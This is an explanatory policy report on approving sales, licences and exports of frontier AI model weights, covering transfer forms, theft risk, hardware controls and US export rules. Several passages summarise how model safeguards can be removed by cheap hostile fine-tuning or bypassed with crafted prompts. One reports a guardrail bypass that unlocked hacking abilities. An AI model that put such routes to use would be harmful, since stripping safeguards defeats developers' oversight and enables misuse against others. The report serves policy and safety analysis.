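# Approval procedures for transferring or selling frontier AI model weights

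## What counts as a transfer of model weights?

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns in training. They are stored in a computer file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. The company that built the model can sell the file, license it, place it on servers in another country, or pass it to a new owner along with the rest of the business. Approval procedures require someone else, usually a government authority, to agree before any of this happens. Legislators wrote most of the current rules to cover exports, company purchases and public releases of models, rather than a plain sale of weights.

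### What weights are

A developer trains a model by running many examples through it and adjusting its numbers, called weights, until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explains in a 2024 report on open models that the final values determine how the model turns an input, such as a user's question, into an output. California's law on frontier AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

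Model weights are large but manageable files. Their size in bytes is roughly the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, has 116.8 billion parameters. OpenAI compressed most of its weights to 4.25 bits each, so the model takes up about 65 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each would need two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Producing the weights is far more expensive than storing them. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government certification of frontier AI, put the training cost of the most capable models of its time at over a hundred million dollars. RAND, a US research organisation, describes the weights as the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work, because they embody its investment in data, algorithms and computing power.

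To run the model, the holder of the weights file also needs processors and software that matches the model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations). For a large model, this usually means space in a commercial data centre.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models, but authors and legislators define the term differently. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable models, trainable for many tasks, that could pose severe risks to public safety. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in the field. California's SB 53 covers models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

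A test of danger requires somebody to evaluate the model before the sale, and Anderljung and colleagues concede that their definition is too imprecise for a regulation. If the test compares a model with the rest of the field, an older model drops out of the frontier class as newer ones overtake it, even though its weights and capabilities haven't changed. A count of training operations is the easiest test to apply because a seller can read the number from its own training records, but the count never falls, so some outdated models stay under review.

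### Holding the weights and using the model

Most leading AI companies keep their weights private and sell access instead. Customers use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send inputs and receive outputs. These models are called closed-weight because only the developer and the companies that host the model for it have the weights file. Every request passes through servers where the developer or its host can log it, refuse it or cut the customer off. NTIA notes that users can still bypass some of a closed model's safeguards with crafted prompts, or remove them by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new examples) if the developer offers this through the API. A developer that notices such abuse can still act on it.

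Somebody who holds the weights needs no such channel. The holder can run the model in private, fine-tune it, shrink it, merge it with other models and copy it. NTIA notes that altering a model in these ways typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training one from scratch. Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's research into weight theft, said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that API monitoring stops mattering once the model runs elsewhere, and that the holder can fine-tune away the developer's guardrails. That leaves "almost nothing to stop an actor" from abusing the model, he said. Nevo was talking about thieves, but a lawful buyer has the same technical freedom, and only the law, the contract and the buyer's own intentions hold it back.

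A transfer of model weights is any act that gives another party possession of the weights, rights over them, or control of the organisation that holds them. An API subscription is therefore not a transfer, however large it is.

### The forms a transfer can take

A developer, Alder, could transfer its closed-weight model to another company, Birch, in several ways. The simplest is to sell a copy. Alder sends Birch the weights for a fixed price and keeps running the model for its own customers. In an assignment, Alder signs over all its rights in the model and promises to delete its own copies. Under a licence, Alder remains the owner and lets Birch run the model on Birch's machines for, say, five years. An ordinary licence leaves Alder free to license the model to other companies on the same terms. Under an exclusive licence, Alder promises to license nobody else and, depending on the terms,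 may have to stop using the model itself, which would make the deal hard to distinguish from an assignment.

Hosting puts the file on someone else's computers without a sale. Alder might place its model in a foreign data centre to give customers there faster answers. A developer can give up much of its control this way, as it does with Amazon's Bedrock service, through which cloud customers use models from several developers. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, a developer delivers its model to Amazon, which copies the developer's software for running and training the model into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. The developer cannot access these accounts, so it cannot see the logs or what customers type.

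Governments can also be hosts. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer, which is on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. According to an article that van der Weij quotes on the forum LessWrong, an OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases. OpenAI had not published o3's weights, but the laboratory was able to run them on its own machine.

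Other deals involve the company itself. If Birch buys all of Alder's shares, Alder still holds the weights and the file may never leave its server, but Birch now controls Alder. The two companies can also merge. Or Birch can hire Alder's leading researchers and license its model while a much smaller Alder carries on, an arrangement that competition authorities have begun to look at. If Alder goes bankrupt, a trustee may sell the weights to the highest bidder to pay its creditors, perhaps months after the engineers have left.

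| Form | What moves | What the seller keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of a copy | The file and a right to use it | Its own copy, all other rights, staff, computing power, know-how |
| Assignment of all rights | The file and every legal right in it | Staff, computing power, know-how, and any copy it fails to delete |
| Exclusive licence | Usually the file, with rights that no other licensee gets | Ownership, staff, computing power, know-how; often a copy, with limits on its use |
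| Ordinary licence | Usually the file and a right to use it | Ownership, its own copy, freedom to license others, the whole organisation |
| Hosting elsewhere | The file, with a right to run it for the developer or its customers | All other rights and the organisation; control over the host's machines only as far as the contract gives it |
| Purchase of the company | Control of everything: file, rights, staff, computing power, know-how | Nothing; the former shareholders have the price |
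| Merger | Everything, into the combined company | Nothing separate; the former shareholders often own part of the combined company |
| Hiring the staff and licensing the model | Key people, their know-how, a licence and usually the file | Ownership of the model, the remaining staff and business |
| Sale by a bankruptcy trustee | Whatever the trustee sells, often only file and rights | Nothing in use; the proceeds go to creditors |

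Possession of the weights, rights to them and control over them can change separately in these deals. A rule that covered only movements of the file would miss a share purchase, and one that covered only changes of ownership would miss hosting and ordinary licences. Buying a company leaves the number of independent holders of the weights unchanged, whereas each sale of a copy adds a holder who is technically able to make more copies.

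In this report, an asset-only sale is a sale or exclusive licence of the weights without the company, its staff or its other operations. An organisational transfer is a purchase, merger or other change of control of the company that holds the weights, and usually includes its staff, computing power and know-how. Deals that combine hiring with a licence fall between the two. A bankruptcy sale can be either, depending on what is left to sell.

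### Why publication is different

A developer can also publish its weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, gives Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma as examples. He adds that "open source", strictly speaking, also requires access to things like the training data and the full method of building the model.

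Publication has no named recipient whom an authority could examine beforehand or hold to a promise afterwards. Some open models come with licences that restrict their use, but NTIA notes that these can be hard to enforce. The developer also cannot take the weights back, because even if a website removes the file, people who have already downloaded it can keep sharing it by other routes. The French company Mistral used such a route from the start, releasing its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. NTIA sees slightly more room for legal takedown requests with the largest models, since their users tend to depend on commercial data centres.

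When a transfer has a named recipient, an authority can ask who owns the buyer, how well it guards its servers and what it wants the model for. The seller can write limits into the contract and sue over a breach. NTIA describes an intermediate option in which a developer gives weights to vetted researchers but not to the public. Weights shared this way can still leak. In early 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it had approved, and within weeks the weights were circulating online. One careless or disloyal recipient can make the weights public, and the original seller can then do no more about it than if it had published them itself.

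For this reason, only part of the large literature on open weights applies to private sales. Its arguments about copies that nobody can recall still apply, but its arguments about anonymous users do not, as long as the recipient doesn't share the weights.

### Approval, notification, registration and later intervention

Governments can be involved in a transfer to very different degrees, and news reports often blur the distinctions. Approval is permission that the parties must get before the transfer. *Certified Safe* defines approval regulation as a rule that a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator explicitly agrees on the basis of safety tests. The definition draws on the US procedures for certifying aircraft types and drugs. Approval of a transfer would apply to the transaction, so the authority would have to judge the recipient as well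 as the model.

Something like approval already exists for access to models. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the White House's request. In *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, Gold (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI had agreed to this, and no statute set out the procedure. Customers could use the model as a service, but OpenAI did not transfer its weights to them.

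A notification duty requires a party to tell an authority about something. Some notification duties include a waiting period, after which the parties may proceed if the authority hasn't objected. In practice, this comes close to approval. Others, such as those in SB 53, require no waiting. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but no official has to approve the deployment. The law defines "deploy" to include making a model available to a third party for copying or modification, so as worded, selling a copy would seem to require a transparency report, unless the buyer's main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

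Registration puts a model, a developer or a holder on an official list. Anderljung and colleagues treat registration and reporting as a way to let regulators see what companies are building, and they treat licensing separately, as one option for enforcing safety standards. With a register of frontier weights, a government would know who has them, but the register would not by itself give it the authority to stop a sale.

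An authority that intervenes after the fact lets the parties act first and can then halt or undo what they did. WPXI's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic took two models offline, days after their release, to comply with a US government order against their use by foreign nationals. Anthropic could do this because customers used the models as a service. Had it sold copies of the weights, it could not have shut them off, and the government would have had to pursue each buyer, possibly in other countries. Late intervention is therefore much weaker against a completed sale of weights than against a service, which strengthens the case for a check beforehand.

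### Should the legal form of the deal matter?

An approval procedure can be tiered, so that the depth of review depends on stated features of the transfer: the model's capability, the recipient, the destination, or the form of the deal. The form of the deal is the most contested of these. The central question here is whether an authority should review a transfer less closely when only the weights move than when the organisation moves with them.

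The argument for a lighter review is that the buyer of a bare file lacks the know-how behind it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, a discrete digital object that a company can lock up on secured servers, with this know-how, which is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The paper reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A buyer who gets only the file, without the researchers who would make it possible to keep up with that pace, owns one model that newer ones will overtake. However, the paper adds that weights can also reveal some of the techniques that went into them.

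But people can misuse a model without help from its makers. A buyer who wants to break into computer networks with it has little need for Alder's research staff. Buying the whole company may even be safer than buying only its assets, because the security team and the people who know the model's faults usually come along, while an asset-only sale can separate the weights from everyone who has looked after them. When his interviewer suggested that stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models arrives, Nevo replied that it depends on what the attacker wants them for, or what the defender is worried about. Likewise, a government has most reason to watch the staff in a sale if it fears a rival's next model, and the weights if it fears what this model can already do.

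## How do the security and control of weights differ from those of a physical asset?

Selling model weights differs from selling a physical asset at almost every step, because weights are information. Suppose that Alder sold Birch a computer-controlled lathe instead of a model. After delivery, Alder would no longer have the lathe, and Birch would have exactly one. If Birch never paid, a court could send bailiffs to take it back. Officials who review exports and company purchases have long dealt with goods like this, and with more dangerous ones such as enriched uranium.

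### Copying and keeping a copy

Copying a model's weights takes only a file transfer, whereas building a second lathe costs nearly as much as building the first. Mistral trained Mistral Large 4, for example, on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. It has about 1.05 trillion parameters, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). Mistral published the model's weights on 29 October 2026, news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports.

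At one byte each, those parameters fill 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit link carries ten billion bits a second, so it can transfer the file in 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. This calculated time assumes that every parameter takes exactly one byte, that the link runs at full speed and carries nothing else, and that the disks at both ends keep up. At half that speed, the copy would take 28 minutes. Compression, which stores each parameter less precisely, shortens the time. The table applies the same calculation to the file sizes that Spider's Web gives for two compressed versions.

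| Version of Mistral Large 4 | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per parameter | 1,050 GB | 14 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Mistral's compressed version | about 610 GB | 8 minutes | 1 hour 21 minutes |
| Smallest community version | about 298 GB | 4 minutes | 40 minutes |

Anybody may download this particular model, but a closed one of the same size would move just as fast.

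Because weights can be copied, the seller can also keep what it sells. If Alder assigns all its rights to Birch and promises to delete the model, it has to find every copy on its servers, in its backups and with its hosting companies. Birch can inspect the places Alder shows it, but it can't prove that no other copy exists. If Birch licenses the model instead, it has to delete its copies when the licence ends, and Alder can't prove that Birch kept none.

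The accounting method that nuclear inspectors use doesn't work for model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of all the nuclear material in a country, backed by seals, cameras and inspections. These accounts can expose a diversion because uranium taken from a store is no longer there. Copying Alder's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so an official register of holders would depend largely on what the holders chose to report.

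### Theft

The theft of model weights is harder to detect than the theft of a physical asset such as a lathe, because the thief can take a copy while the developer still has the model and its customers notice nothing. The developer may learn of the theft from network logs, an informant or the thief's later behaviour, or it may never find out. The size of the file helps somewhat, since a watchful security team would probably notice a terabyte of outgoing traffic, but a patient thief can compress the file or send it out in small pieces.

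Each lawful transfer of model weights raises the risk of theft, because the buyer's copy can also be stolen. If, for illustration, five companies hold a model and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Dividing a stock of uranium equally among five sites also gives thieves more targets, but each site holds only a fifth of the uranium, while each company holds the whole model.

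An authority that reviews a sale has to assess how well the buyer guards its computers, perhaps using the security levels that RAND has drawn up for model weights. If the seller keeps its copy, the sale increases the risk of theft, and even very good security on the buyer's side can only keep that increase small.

### Taking a model back

Physical recalls are slow and expensive, but they can work. *Certified Safe* recounts one from 1937, when an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze. The US Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who retrieved the 234 gallons that remained, but more than 100 people had already died. The recall could end because the quantity was fixed and each bottle seized left fewer to find.

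*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that published weights have "no undo button". A private sale is somewhat easier to undo, because the seller knows who has the file and a court can order the buyer to delete it. The court can fine a dishonest buyer but can't establish that the copies are gone.

Authorities sometimes unwind completed deals, as with Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus. Returning a company's shares takes only paperwork, but it doesn't remove any weights that have already reached the buyer's servers.

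Contracts are weaker for the same reason. According to news.at, Mistral's licence requires anyone who offers Large 4 as a service to get a separate commercial licence, but Mistral can act only on breaches it discovers. Özcan and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which Meta's open models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade. A named buyer has more to lose from a breach, at least if its country's courts would enforce the contract.

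### Safeguards and monitoring after the sale

Like a thief, a lawful buyer of the weights can fine-tune away the safeguards and run the model where the developer can't monitor it. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues, who broke a model's safety training with ten hostile examples for under 20 cents. He also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an attacker can prompt the model itself to write the examples. They add that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken the safeguards, so a buyer that adapts the model to its own business may accidentally make it less safe.

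Uranium is much harder to repurpose than model weights. A buyer of fuel for an ordinary power reactor would need an enrichment plant to enrich it much further before it could be used in a bomb.

Closed models share the weakness if their developer sells fine-tuning as a service, as Gomes objects. Qi and colleagues also ran their cheap attack through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, on a model whose weights OpenAI had kept private. But a developer that runs the service can still intervene.

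Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a more lasting safeguard, because the model never learns the material and fine-tuning has less to bring back. Tse and colleagues report that models built this way resist hostile fine-tuning far more strongly than models patched after training, with no loss on unrelated tasks. The protection is incomplete, because a user can still give the model the missing information through a search tool. An authority reviewing a sale can only ask whether the developer filtered the data, since the weights already exist by then and it is too late to require it.

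Tse and colleagues advise developers who plan an open release to judge the weights by what a capable actor could do with them after fine-tuning, rather than by how the model behaves as released. This applies equally to a private sale, because the buyer could remove safety training that was in place when an authority tested the model. They also recommend lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, partly because publication gives every kind of user access at once, which is less of a concern in a sale to one vetted company.

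When researchers find a flaw in a model that runs as a service, the host can fix it for every customer at once. If several parties hold the weights, each has to install the fix, and some won't. Developers can embed hidden marks in a model to trace altered versions to their source, but Tse and colleagues judge such marks harder to sustain once the developer no longer controls the weights. At a nuclear site, inspectors can add cameras and, in some countries, take environmental samples for traces of undeclared work. A model running on a private machine leaves no comparable traces to collect, though the machine itself may be easier to find.

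### Running the model takes hardware

In one respect, weights are easier to control than the comparison with uranium suggests, because a stolen or resold file does nothing until somebody loads it onto suitable processors. Lautier reports that even the compressed 610-gigabyte version of Mistral Large 4 needs four of Nvidia's data-centre chips, and all the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight, according to news.at. The model uses only about 52 billion of its parameters for each piece of text, which reduces computation but doesn't reduce memory in the same way, because the model uses different parameters for different tasks.

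Running a large model can take less hardware than one might expect. Engineers at Hugging Face, the site where Mistral published Mistral Large 4, ran the model on a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, Spider's Web reports. It produced about 15 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. That is too slow for a commercial service, but at that speed a machine running day and night would generate about 1.3 million tokens a day. The files that fit on such a computer are heavily compressed, and Lautier notes that nobody has published a measurement of how the compression affects quality. Mistral Large 4 is also not the most capable open model, and a larger one would need more memory.

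A buyer who wanted to run thousands of copies of a model at once would have to compete for computing capacity, and would probably have to rent it from a company that could ask what it was for. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, summarises an informal estimate by two of the organisation's researchers that the world's capacity to run models is growing three to four times a year, while demand is growing about ten times. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open models is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors.

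Hardware limits how much a holder can do with a model at any one time, but not how many people can hold copies of the weights. A holder without enough processors today can store the weights until processors get cheaper.

### How quickly weights lose their lead

Weights don't wear out, but their value to a competitor falls as other models catch up. In May 2026, Epoch AI measured how long open models take to match closed ones, using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average lag was about four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's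 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The leading closed developers also don't always release their best models, so the index leaves out some of the most capable models.

A separate analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, supports the point about private tests. It used 17 benchmarks and counted the months between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open one. The lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private-test figure may be somewhat too high, because outside hosting companies sometimes run open models badly. The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports about seven months on a test of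 visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

The commercial lead that a transferred set of weights provides is therefore short. A rival that buys a year-old closed model may get little that it couldn't download for free. Tse and colleagues apply the same reasoning to safety when they assess marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that of models already available. If equally capable models are already cheap and easy to get, releasing another adds little danger.

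But the four months don't show that an older model is safe. If it could help somebody break into a power company's network in January, it can still do so in December, unless the company has improved its defences. A commenter on the LessWrong post says something similar about usefulness: a model that is good enough for a job remains so when better ones appear. The extra danger from selling one more copy falls with time, but only if an open model has caught up in the particular ability that worries the authority. An average over many tests can't establish that, since an open model might match a closed one in mathematics and coding but lack its knowledge of viruses, perhaps because the open model's developer filtered the training data.

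The estimate also covers only models that open developers have already matched, and they may match the next one sooner, later or not at all. An authority that wanted to exempt older models would do better to compare the model's performance on dangerous tasks with that of the open models available in the month of the sale than to count four months from its release. Even then, a series of releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot, Tse and colleagues warn.

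### Encryption software or centrifuges?

Gomes suggests that governments might do better to control something other than the weights of open-weight models, since files are hard to contain. He argues that export controls on physical goods work reasonably well because officials can trace the goods. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption software in much the same way, and failed because people could copy the code. Weights are also files, so he thinks they resemble encryption software more than uranium centrifuges. He adds that restricting access can push users towards unmonitored providers and smuggled chips.

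He would move control to the chips, which are physical and come from very few manufacturers. One proposal that he describes, FlexHEG, would add a tamper-proof enclosure and a small supervising processor to AI chips. Gomes suggests three starting rules:

- Large training runs leave a signed record of the computing power they used.
- The most capable models run only as verified single instances, to prevent unauthorised copies.
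- Chips check in with an authority from time to time, and lose some of their capability if they fail to.

The single-instance rule is the most relevant to sales. If it worked, it would make a model somewhat like the lathe, because a second copy would be useless without permission to run it.

Gomes acknowledges several obstacles to control through hardware. Older chips without these features will keep running for years. Most existing systems for protected computing rely on ordinary processors, which in one test ran models about twelve times more slowly than graphics chips. Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in the eight months to May 2025. A government could also use its power to switch off dangerous computing against computing that it merely dislikes. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers have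 made progress through better use of memory and artificial training data instead of the most advanced chips. Hardware controls may eventually make sales of weights easier to supervise, but an authority deciding on a sale this year can't count on them.

The comparison with encryption also fits closed weights badly. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description of the method, but nobody can write out a frontier model's weights from a description, and training an equivalent takes thousands of chips and a lot of money. Until the developer sells or loses a copy, the file exists in only a few places. *The crypto wars are back*, a blog post by the security company Corgea that is otherwise sceptical of restrictions, concedes that a model running as a service has a real chokepoint and that limits on it are more enforceable than limits on encryption ever were.

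Although the 1990s controls failed, sources disagree about what that period established in law. Lawfare quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that represented the plaintiff in the *Bernstein* case, as saying that the case established code as speech and changed the US export rules for encryption. But Tech Policy Press' *Did the US government just set an AI export precedent* interprets the same period as settling that governments can control intangible code. It finds the rules harder to apply to models that customers reach through an API, because the rules assume that one party sends an identifiable item to another. A sale of weights fits that assumption, so the old rules suit it better than they suit API access.

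A harder objection is that controlling one model's weights doesn't control the capability. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading through export controls. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that two Chinese companies published capable models within days of the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. The article doesn't claim that the Chinese models matched Anthropic's, and it accepts that a control can add friction and delay.

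The time available for review depends on the model. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that a six-month review could outlast a model's lead over the best open model. The authority has a better reason to delay a sale if the model has a capability that no open developer has reproduced. Its best chance to delay the sale is while one company still has the only copies. If a later holder leaks the weights, Gomes's comparison with encryption would then apply.

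## When does sending weights abroad need a licence?

Under current US law, a developer can usually send a model's weights abroad without a licence, because the government's export control list has no category for them. Such a category existed from January 2025 to November 2026, but the government gave up enforcing it two days before companies had to comply. The government can still require a licence by writing to a single company, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. Other rules restrict dealings with particular recipients, such as foreign military-intelligence services.

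### How export licensing works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of goods, software and technology with both military and civilian uses. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations. "Technology" in these rules means information rather than equipment. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the statutory definition covers information, tangible or not, needed to develop, produce or use an item.

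Suppose Alder wants to sell a copy of its weights to Cedar, a French company. Alder first classifies the weights by looking for a category on BIS's control list that describes them. Each category has a code, such as 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Items that the regulations cover but no category describes are classed as EAR99, and most of them can go to most countries without a licence.

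Alder then checks where the weights are going and who will receive them. BIS sorts countries into groups. It applies its strictest rules on AI chips to Macau and to group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Many of the rules depend on where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, because a company in Germany may have a Chinese parent. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that it restricts by name. Some uses, such as military intelligence in certain countries, can require a licence whatever the item's category.

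If the item, destination, recipient and use together require a licence, Alder looks for an exception that lets it proceed without one. If it finds none, it applies to BIS, which grants or refuses the licence. For many items, the regulations set a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review. Sellers do the earlier checks themselves, so one that concludes it needs no licence may never contact BIS.

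The rules still apply after the weights leave the United States. If Cedar resold them to a company in India, that would be a re-export, a movement from one foreign country to another. If it resold them to another French company, that would be an in-country transfer, a change of user or use within one foreign country. In either case, Cedar, not Alder, would have to check whether it needed a US licence.

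A regulation quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. If Alder gives the weights to an Indian engineer in its California office who isn't a US permanent resident, it has exported them to India under this rule. The essay argues that access to weights probably counts as a release of technology.

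### Category 4E091

BIS published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule mainly concerned AI chips, but it also created category 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the rule took effect on 13 January and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. From then on, anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring such weights to any country would have needed a licence or an exception.

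BIS exempted open weights from the licence requirement, and wrote into the security guidelines that nothing in them applied to the intentional publication of weights (BIS, 2025). It also exempted weaker closed models, meaning those trained with fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best open one, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. For example, if matching the best open model would take 3 × 10^26 operations, Alder could export a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 without a licence, even though it was above the basic threshold. A developer that wasn't sure could ask BIS to confirm that its model was exempt.

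Unlike a fixed operation count, this bar would have risen as developers published more capable models and fallen as better training methods reduced the operations needed for a given level of ability. The result would have depended heavily on whose training methods BIS assumed, because an unusually efficient closed model might have used fewer operations than the bar and still outperformed every open model. The test could also have cleared a model with one dangerous ability that no open model had.

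The category also covered some models from foreign developers. If a developer trained its model abroad in a data centre that used advanced chips subject to US export controls, the weights fell under the US regulations. Fine-tuned or compressed versions stayed in the category. A French developer that trained its model in such a data centre would therefore have needed a US licence, or an exception, to send it to India.

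### Which buyers could receive the weights

For weights, the rule divided buyers mainly by headquarters. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 partner destinations could use an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. BIS would have reviewed applications for everyone else under a presumption of denial. The partner destinations were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

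Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes three tiers of countries, with a presumption of approval for the middle one. That presumption fits the rules for chips but not those for weights. A company in Brazil or Poland could expect BIS to approve its chip purchases up to a national limit, but to refuse it the weights of a controlled model. BIS thus treated the weights of the best closed models as more sensitive than a moderate supply of the chips that run them.

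The table shows what would have happened if Alder had sold a closed model in category 4E091 to different buyers.

| Buyer | Result under the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| French company, storing the weights in France | Exception available if the storage met the security conditions |
| French company, storing them in its data centre in Brazil | Exception available on the same conditions |
| French company's office in China | No exception; licence needed |
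| Brazilian company | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| German subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| American-owned company in the United States | No licence |

Sellers of chips under this exception had to get a certificate from the buyer and submit it to BIS, but sellers of weights did not. Alder would have checked the conditions itself, kept records and sent the weights, so BIS might have learned of the sale only from a later inspection.

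### Security conditions for storage abroad

The exception required the buyer to store the weights in a facility that met three sets of security rules, which BIS had written for large data centres abroad. The baseline was the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest every year that the facility met it. The server area could not have windows, and the site needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.

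Other conditions were specific to model weights. The buyer had to store them on dedicated machines that no other organisation used, work out how fast each connection to the weights needed to send data out, and cap it at that rate. If the cap was high enough for somebody to extract the weights through the connection within six months, the buyer could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one for running or fine-tuning the model. Extracting a 1.05-terabyte file, the size of Mistral Large 4 at one byte per parameter, in six months would require about 67 kilobytes a second, which is far slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

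The third set covered staff vetting. The data centre had to screen anyone with unescorted access, exclude people who had worked for the governments, militaries or intelligence services of Macau or the D:5 countries, and run a programme against insider threats.

These conditions addressed the risk that someone would steal a buyer's copy, but they wouldn't have stopped the buyer from removing the model's safeguards or misusing it. BIS relied on the buyer's home country to prevent that.

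BIS chose not to restrict remote use of models. Data centre operators who wanted its standing approval to receive chips needed permission to train a 4E091 model for a company based outside the partner list, but they could sell API access to models. BIS said it would prohibit such access only if equivalent restrictions came into force for computing resources in the United States.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

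The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS's head, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime. The text remained in the official regulations for another eighteen months, and Miller & Chevalier still found it there in mid-2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take, because an unrepealed rule could in principle come back.

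BIS removed the category in November 2026. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips but did not mention model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule, which took effect on 19 November, also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), an alert from a second law firm, confirms the repeal of the Diffusion Rule in general terms.

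Alder could therefore now sell its weights to the Brazilian company in the table without a licence, as long as no other rule applied. It would still have to check the Entity List, the restrictions on use and the embargoes on particular countries. These checks would matter more for the Chinese-owned buyer in Germany, but its parent's nationality alone no longer means Alder needs a licence for the weights. No category now covers frontier models as such, though a lawyer could still argue that a particular model counts as technology for making some other controlled item, such as a weapon component, and so belongs to that item's category.

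BIS now regulates who may rent large numbers of advanced chips in Malaysia but has no standing rule on who may buy the weights of the best American models.

### The letters to Anthropic

BIS can also require a single company to get a licence by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which can be confidential and needs no change to the published regulations. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed such a letter to Anthropic. It required the company to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, or releasing them to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

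Mayer Brown, citing press reports, traces the order to a warning from another American company. Researchers had reportedly found a way to bypass the models' guardrails and unlock their full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them.

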